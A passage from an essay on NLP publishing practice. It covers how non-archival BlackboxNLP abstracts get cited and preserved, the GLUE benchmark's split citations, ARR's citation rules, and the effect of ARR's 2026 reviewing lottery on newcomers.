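Authors can partly make up for a missing Anthology entry with a public copy elsewhere, such as on OpenReview, the website that ARR and many machine learning workshops use to handle submissions. A public OpenReview page shows the paper, its authors and the date, which is enough to cite it. But the organisers decide what is public, and the page normally has no DOI.

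An arXiv preprint is usually the better substitute. It has a date, a permanent identifier and a version history, and the main citation indexes cover it.

Newcomers may have trouble posting to arXiv. Since January 2026, arXiv has automatically endorsed new submitters only if they have both an institutional email address and earlier papers in the relevant field, according to *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026). Other new submitters need a personal endorsement. A student with an experienced co-author can probably get one easily, but an independent researcher with a first paper may not know anyone to ask.

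In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced that it would take surveys and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them, and that workshop review generally wasn't enough. The rule doesn't cover ordinary research papers, so most interpretability abstracts are unaffected. But someone who presents a position paper at a workshop can't count on getting it onto arXiv, and may have to rely on OpenReview or a personal website to preserve it.

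Authors who have promised not to post a preprint under their own names can have ARR publish their submission as an anonymous preprint, which stays anonymous even after review. This makes a dated copy of the work public, but readers can't credit the authors by name.

### How GLUE came to have two references

The GLUE benchmark shows how much difference an Anthology entry can make. Alex Wang and five colleagues posted a preprint about it in April 2018, presented a three-page abstract at BlackboxNLP that November and published the full paper at ICLR in 2019, all under the same title.

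Later papers cite different versions of the GLUE paper. The 2019 paper by Jacob Devlin and colleagues on the language model BERT is one of the most influential in language processing. It cites the three-page abstract on pages 353–355 of the BlackboxNLP proceedings, although the workshop's call described such abstracts as non-archival. Wang and colleagues cite the ICLR version in their own 2019 paper on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE.

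The mix-up is easy to understand, because someone who looks for GLUE in the Anthology finds a complete reference to copy. The Anthology's citation records omit the separate headings that BlackboxNLP used in the table of contents, so only the GLUE entry's length suggests that it is an abstract.

GLUE's citations are also hard to count because they are split between the abstract and the full ICLR paper. Some indexes merge versions with the same title, which hides the split. Others match citations by DOI, which favors the abstract because ICLR papers don't have DOIs.

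This could not have happened to an abstract from the 2019 workshop, which had no entry to copy. Without an entry for the GLUE abstract, researchers would have cited the preprint until the ICLR paper came out, and then ideally the ICLR paper. The GLUE team probably lost little credit from the split, since every version carries their names. The case also doesn't show that printing an abstract attracts citations, because researchers cited GLUE for the benchmark and would have done so anyway.

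An Anthology entry matters more for work that apparently never became a full paper, such as Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman's 2018 abstract. If they had presented it a year later, readers could have cited only the preprint.

Citation studies can't measure how much attention abstracts lost by being left out of workshop proceedings. Saif Mohammad used Google Scholar counts from 2019 to analyse citations to papers in the ACL Anthology, and found that about 56% had at least ten. His data include archival workshop papers and the few abstracts printed in proceedings, but no other workshop abstracts.

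### What other researchers have to cite

ARR's rules require authors to cite every relevant refereed publication. They may be excused for missing unpublished work, especially if it is recent or few people have cited it. Once a refereed version of a preprint exists, they should cite that version, with or without the preprint.

ARR considers a paper contemporaneous if it appeared less than three months before the submission deadline, whether or not it is refereed. Authors don't have to make detailed comparisons with such papers if those comparisons would require more experiments or in-depth analysis.

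Under ARR's reviewer guidelines, a missing reference is a problem only if the work is highly relevant and came out at least three months before the deadline, and posting on arXiv isn't the same as publishing. ACL asks reviewers to point out relevant public research in any form, but generally not to penalise authors for missing work that exists only as a preprint.

These rules give an unprinted abstract little protection. Someone could argue that it is refereed, since reviewers at BlackboxNLP have assessed it, but it isn't a publication, or ARR would refuse the full paper. Authors can't reasonably call the abstract unpublished when they submit the full paper and then insist that rivals cite it as a publication.

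Under ACL's broader citation policy, authors should cite relevant earlier work however it was presented, so a researcher who takes an idea from a poster should credit the poster. In practice this depends on the researcher's honesty, because a reviewer who missed the poster would not know the idea came from it.

Suppose one group presents an abstract at BlackboxNLP on October 28, 2026, and another group then submits the same finding to ARR. Until late January 2027, the second group doesn't have to make a detailed comparison, even if the first group published an archival paper. After that, ARR would expect the second group to cite an archival paper but might still excuse a missed abstract.

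ARR counts the three months back from a paper's original deadline, so rivals who first submitted on October 12, 2026 and resubmit a year later still need to compare their paper only with work published by mid-July 2026.

These rules cover citation and comparison, not who made a discovery first. Researchers usually settle that by looking for the earliest public version. A title in a programme shows that a group was working on a subject, but rarely what it had found. Authors worried about priority should post a preprint by the day of the workshop, unless they have promised ARR not to.

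### Publication records and ARR's new policy

An author's publication record now also affects whether ACL Rolling Review (ARR) will review their next paper. In May 2026, ARR received 17,087 submissions, 62% more than in January, while its pool of qualified reviewers grew by only 23%, to 10,636. At three reviews per paper, each reviewer would have had to write almost five reviews. *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (ARR, 2026) reports that 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record.

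Since October 2026, ARR has guaranteed review only to submissions that come with a qualified reviewer or chair. This person is usually one of the authors but can be someone else who knows the paper and vouches that it is ready for a top conference. One person can support at most two submissions, which may require up to ten reviews. All other submissions enter a lottery for any remaining capacity, and ARR rejects those not drawn without review. Resubmissions also need a qualified person.

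The odds in the lottery depend on how many reviews these people write. The estimates here assume that the May figures repeat, that 62% of submissions come with a reviewer, and that every paper needs three reviews. If reviewers write three reviews for each submission they support, the lottery has no places. If they write four, ARR could review about 54% of the unsupported papers, and if they write five, the maximum, it could review all of them. The real odds will differ because some people serve as chairs and others volunteer without submitting a paper.

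Archival workshop papers have given authors limited help in qualifying as reviewers. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) required two papers at main ACL venues, including Findings, plus a third in the Anthology or at a major machine learning or AI venue. The table applies that wording to different kinds of work.

| Type of work | Could be one of the first two papers | Could be the third paper |
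|---|---|---|
| Main ACL conference or Findings paper | yes | yes |
| Main ICML, NeurIPS or ICLR paper | no | yes |
| Archival BlackboxNLP paper | no | yes |
| BlackboxNLP abstract from 2018 | no | yes, read literally |
| Later BlackboxNLP abstract | no | no |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop paper | no | no, most likely |

The 2018 abstracts qualify only because the rule refers to papers in the Anthology, and ARR presumably didn't have them in mind.

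ARR broadened its criteria in August 2026 and has since added more venues, so archival workshop papers probably count at least as much as before, though non-archival ones probably still don't count. ARR checks authors' records through OpenReview profiles, the Anthology and DBLP, a computer science bibliography that mainly covers published work. The current criteria are on ARR's qualifications page.

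People without enough publications can apply for manual verification if they have an excellent record of reviewing for ARR, including as secondary reviewers. ARR also plans to match newcomers with mentors, and notes that workshops may accept reviewers who don't yet meet its requirements, which would at least give them practice.

Presenting an extended abstract as a poster at BlackboxNLP may help a newcomer meet a qualified researcher who is willing to support the full paper. This is a big favour, since it uses one of the researcher's two places and could mean five extra reviews. In 2026 the workshop also came too late for ARR's October deadline.

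Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) simulated a related rule in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*. For its 2027 conference, ICLR limits authors who have never published at a major venue to one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. In the simulation, the newest authors made up about 29% of all authors but led 76% of the papers the rule blocked, and the blocked papers were about as good as the rest.

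The second result depends partly on the model's assumption that newcomers have the same range of ability as everyone else. Unlike ICLR's rule, ARR's lets outsiders support a paper and gives unsupported papers a chance in the lottery, but it affects many more submissions. ICLR's rule blocked 3.6% of papers in the simulation, whereas 38% of ARR's May submissions would have gone into the lottery.

ARR's main defence is that it has to limit its reviewers' workload, whatever the quality of the papers. It decided against exempting a newcomer's first submission because most people who submitted unsupported papers had submitted only one, so the exemption would have let most of those papers back in.

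### Who pays for weak credit

Defenders of the abstract track usually argue that weak credit is necessary to keep the full paper eligible elsewhere. This is right about formal credit, because the main venues refuse published work. An established group that goes on to publish the full paper loses little, since people soon cite the full paper instead. This happened with most of the 2018 abstracts that can be followed.

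Non-archival status is a bigger disadvantage for a student who applies for a PhD place or a job before the full paper comes out. It also hurts researchers who leave a project unfinished, or whose full paper never gets accepted, because the abstract may be all they have to show for the work. A student who is applying early may do better with an archival paper at BlackboxNLP or a student workshop. The EACL 2027 Student Research Workshop advertises that publishing there can improve students' publication records.

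ARR's new policy makes the non-archival option worse for newcomers without a qualified supporter. They give up the same credit as before, but keeping their work eligible for ARR may only get them a place in a lottery. An archival BlackboxNLP paper would give them a publication without a lottery, though it wouldn't qualify them to review under the 2025 criteria either, unless they already had two papers at main ACL venues.

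The defence of non-archival abstracts doesn't justify making them hard to find. Most main venues allow preprints, so a PDF on the workshop's website shouldn't make the full paper ineligible. Until 2024, ACL's anonymity period was a good reason for caution. BlackboxNLP could now post every abstract by default and let authors opt out if they have promised ARR not to post a preprint.
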